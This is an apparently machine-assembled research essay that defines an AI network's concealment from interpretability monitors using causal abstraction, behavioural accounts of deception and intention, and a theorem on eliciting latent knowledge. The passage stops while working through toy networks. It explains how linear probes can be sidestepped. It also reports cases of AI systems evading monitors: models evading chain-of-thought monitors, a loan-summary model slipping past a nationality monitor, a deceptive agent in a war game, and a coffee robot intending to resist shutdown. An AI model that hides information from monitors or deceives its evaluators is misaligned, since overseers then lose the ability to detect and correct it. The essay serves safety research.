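# Defining concealment from interpretability monitors through causal abstraction

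## Activations, monitors and causal models

An interpretability monitor is a program that reads a neural network's internal activity as the network runs and flags activity that suggests something an overseer would want to know. Developers of large language models already monitor the models' outputs and their chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But a model can state a falsehood confidently, and its written reasoning can leave out whatever led to the answer. The written reasoning has also become weaker evidence recently. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade them. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same overview describes a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability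 compared with GPT-5.6.

Researchers build interpretability monitors to catch what a network's outputs and written reasoning omit, but these monitors can miss things too. A network may compute with one internal record of a fact while the monitor reads another, or reads nothing that tracks the fact. To decide whether such a network hides the fact from the monitor, researchers must first state exactly what the network computes with and what the monitor reads. One definition of concealment, assembled from published parts, uses the theory of causal models to do this.

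### What a monitor reads

A neural network takes numbers as input. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes a list of numbers for each token. The list at a given layer and token position is the activation, written h. In a large model, h has thousands of entries.

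Training sets the network's arithmetic, and no engineer decides what any one entry in an activation vector represents. Individual entries usually don't correspond to human concepts. Researchers have long known that individual neurons help represent several concepts at once, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that single neurons are too small a unit for interpreting a network. A concept more often corresponds to a pattern across many entries, and in the simplest case to a direction in the space of possible activations.

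A monitor is any procedure that turns activations into a score or a flag. The simplest one is a linear probe. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an answer is false. Call this fact the concept variable C, with the value 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is true. The overseer collects answers whose truth is already known, runs the model on them, records h each time, and fits a list of weights w, as long as h, so that the following score tends to be high when C is 1 and low when C is 0:

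score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The monitor flags the answer when the score exceeds a threshold. With h = (2, −1, 3) and w = (0.5, 1, 1), the score is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, so a monitor with a threshold of 2 flags the answer. If the activation changes to (4, −2, 3), the score is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 again, although two of the three entries have doubled. A linear probe's score changes when the activation moves along w and stays the same when it moves perpendicular to w. An activation with 4,000 entries can therefore change in 3,999 independent directions without affecting the score.

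A monitor's true positive rate is the share of cases with C = 1 that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of cases with C = 0 that it flags. If 100 of 1,000 answers are false, a monitor that flags 80 of the false answers and 45 of the 900 true ones has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. More than a third of its 125 flags are still mistaken, because true answers are so much more common than false ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

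A probe with good rates shows that an outsider can decode the concept from h, but the network may never use that part of h. Probes became popular in the 2010s, when researchers used them to test whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit this work with a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but caution that researchers must consider carefully which conclusions the presence of information supports. Researchers test whether probes and networks rely on the same thing by changing the activation and observing what follows.

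### Causal models and interventions

Structural causal models describe such changes mathematically. Each variable in a model has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives its value from the values of other variables. In an example from the preprint of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), X is a digit from 0 to 9 whose mechanism always gives 0, and Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5. Without intervention, X is 0 and Y is false.

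An intervention replaces the function for one or more variables with a constant and recomputes everything downstream. Setting X to 7 makes Y true, but setting Y to true leaves X at 0, because X does not depend on Y. Statistical claims differ from causal ones because they can also run from Y to X. If X varied on its own, someone who observed that Y was true could infer that X exceeded 5. A probe makes this statistical kind of inference. It predicts C from h, but does not predict what would happen if h changed.

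A neural network is a structural causal model. Its variables are the inputs, the neurons in each layer and the outputs. A neuron's mechanism is the formula that computes it, typically a weighted sum of the previous layer followed by a simple nonlinear function. An intervention overwrites some of the network's activations midway through a run, and the remaining layers then compute from the new values. Adding the monitor to this model as another variable, with the mechanism score = w·h, makes its response to an intervention as well defined as the network's.

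Geiger and colleagues point out that anyone with a neural network's weights can measure and manipulate its small parts with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. In one sense, every causal fact about the network is known in advance. Researchers still lack a description at a level people can use, with variables such as "this answer is false" in place of millions of multiplications, and some assurance that the description is true of the network and not just plausible.

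### When a simple model describes a complicated one

Causal abstraction provides this assurance. It holds between a detailed, low-level causal model and a simpler, high-level one when the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of matching interventions on the detailed model.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the idea with an election. In the low-level model, 99 people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign for it can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The high-level model leaves out the individual voters and keeps only the three group totals and the winner. One can find an advertisement's effect on the totals by airing it in the low-level model and adding up the votes by group, or by airing it in the high-level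 model and computing the totals directly. The high-level model is faithful if both methods always give the same result.

The example also shows that not every low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart. Fixing voter 3's vote has no clear meaning in a model that contains only totals, but fixing all 33 votes in a group does, because it fixes that group's total.

An earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), let the analyst choose the translation of interventions separately from the translation of states. Beckers and Halpern object that this admits pairs of models that plainly describe different situations. In one of their counterexamples, both models have two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, but X₂ copies X₁ in the first model and is independent of it in the second. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, the second allows only interventions that set both variables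 to the same value, and these are paired with each other, then the two models agree on every permitted intervention. Each therefore counts as a transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. Beckers and Halpern instead let the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. Setting X₁ in the first model must then correspond to setting X₁ in the second, where X₂ does not follow, so the models no longer match. They also require every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state, so that the simple model cannot contain possibilities with no counterpart in the detailed one.

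The version in use for neural networks is what Beckers and Halpern call constructive abstraction. It rests on an alignment map, which has two parts. The first sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the high-level model ignores. The second is a rule for each group that converts its low-level values into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. Together these rules give a translation of whole states, written τ, and τ fixes a translation of interventions, written ω. Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one, and let a subscript mark the intervention under which a model runs. In this notation the condition of Geiger and colleagues reads, for every low-level intervention i that has a high-level counterpart:

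τ(L with i) = H with ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simple model. This must hold for intermediate variables as well as outputs, and for combinations of interventions. A simple model can fail this condition even if it gets all the ordinary outputs right.

### One swap, by hand

Researchers in this setting most often use interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces one part of the activation with the value it has when the network runs on a second input, the source. The inserted value is therefore always one that the network produces on some input without intervention, and the alignment map gives its high-level meaning.

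A network that adds three numbers is small enough to work through. The Stanford AI Lab uses one in a blog post on the method; the weights and most of the numbers here are different. The inputs are a, b and c, and there are three hidden neurons:

L₁ = c, L₂ = a, L₃ = a + b, output = L₁ + L₃

The second neuron, L₂, has a weight of zero on the output. The high-level hypothesis is that the network first adds a and b and then adds c. The simple model therefore has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and the mechanism output = S + c. The alignment map pairs S with L₃, pairs c with L₁ where c enters the final sum, and leaves out L₂.

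Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the simple model, the base gives S = 3 and an output of 6, and the source gives S = 9 and an output of 15. Replacing S in the base run with its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12, which isn't the correct sum for either input. The corresponding replacement in the network, which inserts L₃ = 9 from the source run into the base run, where L₁ is still 3, also gives 12.

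| Run | Inputs | S, or L₃ | c, or L₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base with S from the source | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The idle neuron, L₂, illustrates the earlier point about probes, because it encodes a but does not affect the output. A probe with weights (0, 1, 0) on the three hidden neurons reads a from L₂ without error, but setting L₂ to its source value of 4 in the base run leaves the output at 6.

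A trained network seldom has a separate neuron for each useful quantity. Suppose the hidden layer has just two neurons, N₁ = 2S + c and N₂ = S + 2c, and the output is (N₁ + N₂)/3, which again equals S + c. The base gives the activation (9, 9) and the source gives (24, 21). Swapping N₁ alone gives an output of 11, and swapping N₂ alone gives 10, so neither neuron plays the role of S. The quantity (2N₁ − N₂)/3 equals S, which is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Changing it from 3 to 9 while holding c at 3 makes the activation (21, 15) and the output 12. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to such cases by re-describing the activation in new coordinates, performing the swap there, and translating back. The method distributed alignment search finds suitable coordinates by learning a rotation of the activation from data.

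### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single successful swap is weak evidence because a wrong alignment can pass it by coincidence. Another network might also add three numbers perfectly but group them differently, with hidden neurons K₁ = a and K₂ = b + c. If someone wrongly aligns S with K₂ and repeats the swap above, the network adds K₂ = 11 from the source to K₁ = 1 from the base and outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The results match only because c exceeds a by the same amount, 2, in both inputs. With (1, 3, 5) as the base, which the Stanford AI Lab chose, the hypothesis predicts 9 + 5 = 14, but this network still outputs 12.

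Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, removes such accidents by counting over many swaps. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, which gives 8 inputs and 64 pairs of base and source. The first network, with S aligned to L₃, matches the prediction on all 64 pairs, so its IIA is 100%. The second network, with S aligned to K₂, matches on 24 pairs, so its IIA is 37.5%. Both networks add correctly every time, so ordinary testing of outputs cannot tell them apart. The Stanford AI Lab reports that real models can also have perfect behavioural accuracy and imperfect IIA. Accuracy on outputs is the special case of IIA in which base and source are always the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

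Geiger and colleagues exhaustively check a network on a somewhat richer task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. They built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, aligned four neurons of its first hidden layer with each intermediate variable, and ignored the next layer. In one swap, the base has a matching first pair and a mismatched second pair, so the output is "false". Replacing the values of the four neurons for the second pair with their values from a source in which that pair matches changes the output to "true", as the algorithm predicts. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two. The network and the algorithm give the same output for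 all of them.

Researchers can't run every swap on a language model, and an exact match would be too much to expect. They therefore sample inputs and treat IIA as a graded measure of how faithful the high-level model is. The result depends on both the sampled inputs and the alignment. In the network that adds b and c first, for example, pairing S with K₁ instead of K₂ raises the IIA from 37.5% to 50%, although neither neuron computes a + b. A low IIA can thus mean either that the high-level model is wrong or that the analyst looked in the wrong part of the activation. The conclusions that a high IIA supports depend on how much freedom the analyst had in choosing the map.

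## Defining deception and intent by behaviour

A behavioural definition of deception counts a network as deceptive if its choices, across a range of circumstances, follow the pattern that deception would produce. It does not refer to the network's internals, so it needs neither a simple model of the network nor an alignment map. The same definition applies to a language model, a game-playing agent and a person, and someone without access to a model's weights can test whether the model meets it.

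The approach also lets researchers use words, such as "intention", that many of them avoid. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) mention a study of manipulation in which the researchers claim only that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and a definition of lying for language models that omits the intention to deceive because its authors thought intention had no clear definition for such models. Ward and colleagues define intention so that an observer can test for it by changing an agent's circumstances and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

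### Structural causal games

These definitions use structural causal games, which add players to structural causal models. Chance variables describe the state of the world, decision variables are the players' choices, and utility variables are what the players try to maximize. An arrow from one variable to another usually means that the second depends on the first, but an arrow into a decision variable means that the player observes the first variable before choosing.

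Chance and utility variables have mechanisms, as in any causal model, but decision variables do not. The players supply these by choosing policies, which are rules that map what a player observes to what it does. The game starts with the draw of a setting, which contains all the randomness in the game. The setting and the policies together determine every other variable. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own policy.

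In this framework, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The behavioural definitions all depend on this ability to adapt, because they compare what an agent does with what it would do in other circumstances.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an early definition that uses neither belief nor intention. In its example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the system observes which. The system chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. The system gains 1 if its action suits its type and loses 1 otherwise, and it gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. In one equilibrium, the system always helps and the human never shuts it down, though the human would shut down an unhelpful system.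 A human who could observe the system's type would shut it down half the time. The system has an incentive to deceive because it has a reason to influence the human's decision, that reason would disappear if the human observed the system's type, and the human would then act differently. Under this definition, nobody has an incentive to deceive a player about a variable that player already observes. The definition is deliberately broad and covers both lies of omission and deception that is a side effect of another aim, but adding intention narrows it.

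### Belief, intention and deception

The later definitions still refer only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) state them in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. The second condition excludes agents that would act the same way in both cases. For example, if a commuter takes the train whatever the weather, taking it does not show a belief that it is raining. A belief in φ is false if φ is false.

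Intention is harder to define, because an action has many effects and the agent may want only some of them. Under Ward and colleagues' initial test, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed that outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to receive the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew that he would. Lawyers call this kind of intention direct intent. A wider notion, indirect intent, includes the almost certain side effects of what an agent directly intends.

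The same test identifies intended means as well as intended ends. A robot that fetches coffee must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could leave any of them out of its plan if that step were certain to happen anyway. This matters for AI safety because researchers worry about goals, such as avoiding shutdown, that a system might pursue only as a means to something else.

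The test needs one refinement for actions with several reasons and another for outcomes that happen by luck. Alice gives to charity to help, to look generous and to receive a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. The test must therefore make a whole set of outcomes certain. No smaller set may be enough, or else receiving the charity's newsletter would count as intended too. In the second case, a spy signals to enemy submarines to send them into a minefield. If a submarine misses the signal and sails into the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this. The test therefore makes outcomes certain only in particular settings, and the set of settings must also be as small as possible.

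Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative that was open to it, U its total utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y in the chosen settings if, for some π̂,

expected U under π ≤ expected U under π̂, with Y fixed at the values it takes under π

and no smaller choice of outcomes or settings satisfies the inequality. In this version the expectations come from the agent's own picture of the world. Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, runs over a pedestrian on the way and later learns that the pedestrian was his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

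Philosophers commonly define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Sahbane and colleagues translate this into three conditions. A signaller S deceives a target T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about φ, and S does not believe φ. S must intend to cause T's decision rather than T's belief, because beliefs in these games show only in decisions. Taken literally, the conditions do not require S's action to have caused the false belief.

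### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate all three definitions with a small game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It observes its own strength, then either defends or retreats. T observes this move but not S's strength, and decides whether to attack. T receives 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S receives 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

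Suppose T attacks only after a retreat. The possible results are then as follows.

| S's type | S's move | T's response | S's utility | T's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | No attack | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreat | Attack | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | No attack | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreat | Attack | 1 | 1 |

Both types do better by defending. A weak S would rather retreat, but retreating would bring an attack. S therefore always defends and expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Because S always makes the same move, T learns nothing from it. T does best by holding off, which is correct 90% of the time, while attacking would be correct 10% of the time. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

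The test for S's intention compares its policy of always defending with an honest one that defends when strong and retreats when weak. Against T's actual policy, the honest policy would earn S 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, slightly less than the 2.9 from always defending. If T were certain not to attack, always defending would still earn 2.9, but the honest policy would earn 3 whether S is strong or weak. S would then have no reason to reject honesty, so S intends to prevent an attack. Under Ward and colleagues' refinement about settings, it is enough to fix T's decision in the games where S is weak, because a strong S defends under either policy and T does not attack it. S therefore intentionally prevents an attack only when it is weak.

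When S is weak, T does not attack. T would also not have attacked if it had observed that S was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong, while S does not believe that it is strong. All three conditions hold, and S deceives T in one game out of ten on average.

S directly observes whether it is weak or strong, but it defends either way, so by the behavioural definition it believes neither. The third condition still holds, because it requires only that S not believe it is strong. A behaviourist can recover what S knows by changing the game so that T is certain not to attack. A weak S would then retreat and a strong S would defend, so S's behaviour would depend on its strength. Observing behaviour may therefore miss an agent's knowledge in the circumstances where an observer most wants to detect it.

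Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks the three conditions in every setting of a game. They used it as a shield during training, so that the learning agent could adopt a better policy only if it passed the check. In the war game, the shielded agent learned the best honest policy, while the unshielded agent learned to deceive. Training S as if its move could not influence T also produced honesty in that game. This method failed in a second game, where S reports a number to T and is rewarded only through T's bet on it, because removing the influence left S with nothing to learn from. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in this game too. Both were toy games with one time-step and a fixed policy for T, and checking every setting might well be impossible in realistic environments.

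### Intent without access to goals

Calculating the inequality requires the agent's utilities and its model of the world, which an observer of a real AI system does not have. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses neither. They represent the agent by a policy oracle, a function that gives the policy the agent would adopt under each possible intervention on its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if its policy changes when someone fixes that outcome, again with the smallest possible sets of outcomes and settings.

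They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always adopts the best policy, under every intervention, and that changes policy only for a strict gain. For one half of the proof, suppose that fixing the outcomes makes the agent switch from π to π̂, although the inequality does not hold. Fixing the outcomes at the values they take under π does not change what π earns. So π still earns strictly more than π̂ after the intervention, and an agent that always adopts the best policy would not have switched. The further a system is from this ideal, the less we can learn from the behavioural test about any goals it might have.

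Researchers applied the test to two agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and normally finds a coin at the right end. One agent had trained only on such levels, and the other on levels with coins in various places. On ordinary levels, both run right and reach the coin. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the first agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The second agent collected the coin wherever it appeared, and when the coin was directly in front of it, it no longer headed for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin.

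They also applied the test to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When asked whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended to get help to the user. In another trial, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

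In a third trial, GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the text was for, but the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The experimenters wanted to fix one outcome, but their change to the prompt had other effects. Rewriting a prompt gives less precise control than overwriting an activation.

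### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

A looser version of the behavioural view does not require a formal game. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it does. Someone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often make a good guess at the third. People already reason this way about language models. For example, a programmer may notice that a model "thinks" the project uses a different software tool, correct this in the prompt, and get the expected improvement.

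On this account, an internal representation of a proposition might be enough for belief, but it isn't necessary. Smith and colleagues consider a table that stores a language model's response to every input. An observer might classify some responses as strategic deception by external criteria, even though the entries would share no pattern that an internal classifier could find. The example shows why a behaviourist might distrust any definition that depends on how a system works inside. However, such a table could never exist in practice, and some philosophers would deny that it has beliefs, because they think belief requires the right internal structure.

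The account limits how exact an attribution of belief can be. Suppose a man arrives at his office without his keycard and says he left it at home. He may believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and these beliefs may predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters. Smith and colleagues accept that there may be no further fact about which belief he has.

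Such attributions are harder to make for language models than for people or animals, partly because models' beliefs depend so much on context. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another developer's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But with the role-playing prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the instruction "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always restored its usual identity. A model that contradicts an earlier statement may therefore be lying, playing a role or responding to a changed belief.

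Researchers are also unsure what goals language models have, if any. Biologists can start from an animal's interest in food, safety and mates when they infer its beliefs. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and many combinations of the two predict the same action. Beliefs are even harder to infer from conversation. The best evidence that a person is lying is often that they act against their own words, but a chat model's only actions are its statements. If two statements conflict, it is unclear which one reflects the model's belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that write software or use other tools may provide better evidence.

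These uncertainties matter when a model's behaviour gets past a monitor. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that earlier researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, given how narrow the training was, but think that only further experiments could settle the question. One such experiment, suggested by the guarantee test, would be to let the model learn that no monitor would read its summary. If it had been planning to conceal its reasons, it might then begin to mention nationality openly,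 whereas a habit of harsh wording would persist.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Better experiments could reduce all these uncertainties, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that remains even if every answer in training receives correct feedback. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021, means training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including about matters its developers cannot check.

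They describe the problem with causal influence diagrams, which have the same chance, decision and utility variables as structural causal games. In one of their examples, an AI weather reporter receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and gives an answer. The developers see the same measurements, so they can reward correct answers about the temperature. But if the question is whether the sun was shining, they have no measurement of sunshine to check the answer against. Sunshine is a latent variable for the developers, so they cannot make the reward depend on it directly, although the agent may be able to infer it from its effects on the measurements.

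An agent in this framework is again a policy oracle. It is robustly capable if it adopts the best policy under every change to the environment. Suppose the agent's reward depends on the actual weather, and the wind gauge jams so that it always reads zero. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other measurements or from how often it is windy.

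Friedl and colleagues distinguish the actual causal structure of the environment from the agent's own model of it. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's model makes most probable given the agent's observations. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when repeating one of their mistakes. This definition of honesty refers to the agent's subjective model, so it goes beyond the purely behavioural definition of belief.

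Rewarding an agent for true answers can fail to make it honest on questions that the training did not include, even if the agent is capable and informed enough that honest and truthful answers are the same. Suppose an agent learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. It may learn to report whether the code works or to report what the engineer would conclude. Every training example rewards both policies equally. They give different answers when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that learns the second policy an evaluation simulator.

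### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has four premises. First, the training rewards answers that agree with the evaluator's best guess. Second, the evaluator makes no mistakes in the circumstances that occur in training. Third, the evaluator does make mistakes in at least one other circumstance. Fourth, the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. It follows that the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

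The proof compares two utility functions. The first assigns 1 to the most probable answer given the agent's information, and the second assigns 1 to the answer the evaluator would give. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies maximise both functions there. An agent that models the world accurately and maximises the second function everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training by either standard, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. When the evaluator is mistaken, this agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess, so it is not honest.

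Friedl and colleagues derive this from a more general lemma about goals that training cannot distinguish. In CoinRun, for example, "get the coin" and "reach the end" reward the same behaviour as long as the coin is always at the end of the level. The first agent learned to reach the end, though the intended goal was to get the coin.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If agents can learn to predict these mistakes, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator, because it earns more reward by agreeing with the evaluator than by giving its own best guess. If the mistakes are random, an agent that cannot predict them may still do best by being honest. The main theorem, which assumes perfect training feedback, shows that dishonesty is possible but gives no indication of how likely it is.

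Friedl and colleagues' proof covers only strategies that meet the indifference condition, although they state more broadly in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. They also assume that questions concern the values of variables, and that developers and agent divide the world into the same variables. Advanced systems may not share human concepts, in which case it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a human question. Relaxing this second assumption would probably make honesty harder to secure.

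### What a behaviourist can reply

A behaviourist can accept the theorem and keep the definitions, because the theorem limits what developers can guarantee from their training data but does not settle what deception is. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator behave the same way in training but differently elsewhere. A behavioural definition covers every circumstance, including those in which the evaluator is mistaken, so it can distinguish the two agents. For example, an agent might call faulty code sound and then decline to use it in its own task. On the behavioural account, that choice would reveal a belief that contradicts its answer.

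The indifference premise can also be challenged, because real training algorithms do not choose at random among all the agents that would score perfectly. They may favour simpler ones, for example, and an agent that reports its own best guess might be simpler than one that also models its evaluator. But it might be more complicated if the evaluator's judgement is easier to predict than the truth. Because the premise describes what developers know, the behaviourist needs evidence about which agents training favours, and the possibility that it favours honest ones is not enough.

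Experimenters can gather some of this evidence by deliberately making evaluators worse. They might plant faults in the code, record them, and ask an engineer to judge the code in only a few minutes. The experiment would then expose an agent that imitates the engineer. This works because a variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. But the experiment cannot expose an agent that imitates the better-informed experimenters. Some questions will remain that nobody can check, and developers most need an honest system for these.

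Interpretability monitors face a version of the same problem. If an overseer fits a linear probe to labels that are all correct, the probe may track either "this answer is false" or "the overseer would call this answer false", because the two coincide throughout the data. Reading activations does not by itself remove this ambiguity, but it gives researchers more to examine, since two networks with the same outputs in training may compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

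The behaviourist has more trouble with a single run, because applying the definitions requires knowing what the agent would do in circumstances that have not occurred. An overseer may have to decide about one answer immediately. A capable model could also imitate a weaker one so well that no practical set of tests would tell them apart. In the war game, T has a similar problem. T sees S defend, but S defends whether it is weak or strong, so studying that move more closely would not help. T would need to observe S's strength directly, and then S could not deceive T about it.

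An interpretability monitor is meant to add that observation. A behaviourist could treat the monitor as another target and ask whether the network would act differently if the monitor were guaranteed not to flag it. But the monitor responds to activations, so the network can mislead it without changing any output. To cover this case, the behavioural definitions would have to count activations among the network's actions, and would then depend on the network's internals.

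## Defining concealment as a gap between what is used and what is read

The causal view of concealment refers to a network's internals from the start. It compares what the network computes with to what the monitor's score tracks. Let C again be the concept variable, such as "this answer is false". On the causal view, a network conceals C from a monitor if three clauses hold:

1. The network uses C. Some part of the activation, written u, has a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for C, so replacing u with its value from another input changes the output as the corresponding change in C should.
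2. The monitor does not read C. On ordinary runs, in which nobody intervenes, the monitor's score does not separate the cases where C is 1 from those where C is 0.
3. The gap depends on the monitor. It would not exist if the monitor had played no part in selecting the representation.

If the use and reading clauses both hold, the monitor has a blind spot, whatever the cause. The dependence clause separates concealment from other blind spots, such as those caused by a badly made monitor.

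This definition combines ideas from several papers, none of which states it in full. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It distinguishes the concepts a model relies on from the concepts it expresses in its activations or outputs. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. One can test this by swapping the gender component between applicants and checking whether the score changes. The paper also uses the term "circumvention" for cases where a behaviour survives training against a probe in a form the probe no longer reports. Circumvention resembles concealment, but it does not require an intervention to establish that the network uses what the probe misses.

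The use clause calls for interventions because ordinary runs cannot show which facts a network uses. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes image classifiers that made no errors on new images after training on up to 60,000. The intended causal model uses shape, but the classifiers disagreed with it on half of the interventions on a single variable because they had learned to use colour. The reading clause concerns ordinary runs because those are the only runs a deployed monitor sees.

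### Five small networks

Five toy networks show how the information a network uses can differ from the information a monitor reads. In each, the activation has three entries, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), and C is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same monitor computes the score h₁ + h₂ for all five networks and flags an answer if the score exceeds 0.5.

The output is a single number, which equals C in every network except the idle one. An overseer who could recognise C in the output would not need a monitor, so the output stands for behaviour that the overseer has not connected with C. For example, the model might tend to change the subject after a false answer.

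The last column of the table shows whether the monitor reads C causally, meaning that its score changes when an intervention changes the used representation.

| Network | Activation | Output | Used representation | Read on ordinary runs? | Read causally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (C, 0, 0) | h₁ | h₁ | Yes | Yes |
| Copied | (C, 0, C) | h₃ | h₃ | Yes | No |
| Rerouted | (0, 0, C) | h₃ | h₃ | No | No |
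| Masked | (C, −C, 0) | h₁ | h₁, or the component along (1, −1, 0) | No | Depends on the swap |
| Idle | (0, 0, C) | Constant | None | No | Does not apply |

In the direct network, the monitor and the output both depend on h₁. Suppose the base input leads to a true answer and the source input to a false one. Replacing h₁ in the base run with its source value changes the activation from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), and both the output and the monitor's score rise from 0 to 1.

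In the rerouted network, the corresponding swap of h₃ also changes the output from 0 to 1, but the score stays at 0. The swap gives the predicted output for all four combinations of base and source values, so h₃ has an IIA of 100%. h₁ and h₂ are always 0, so the monitor never flags anything and has a blind spot at h₃.

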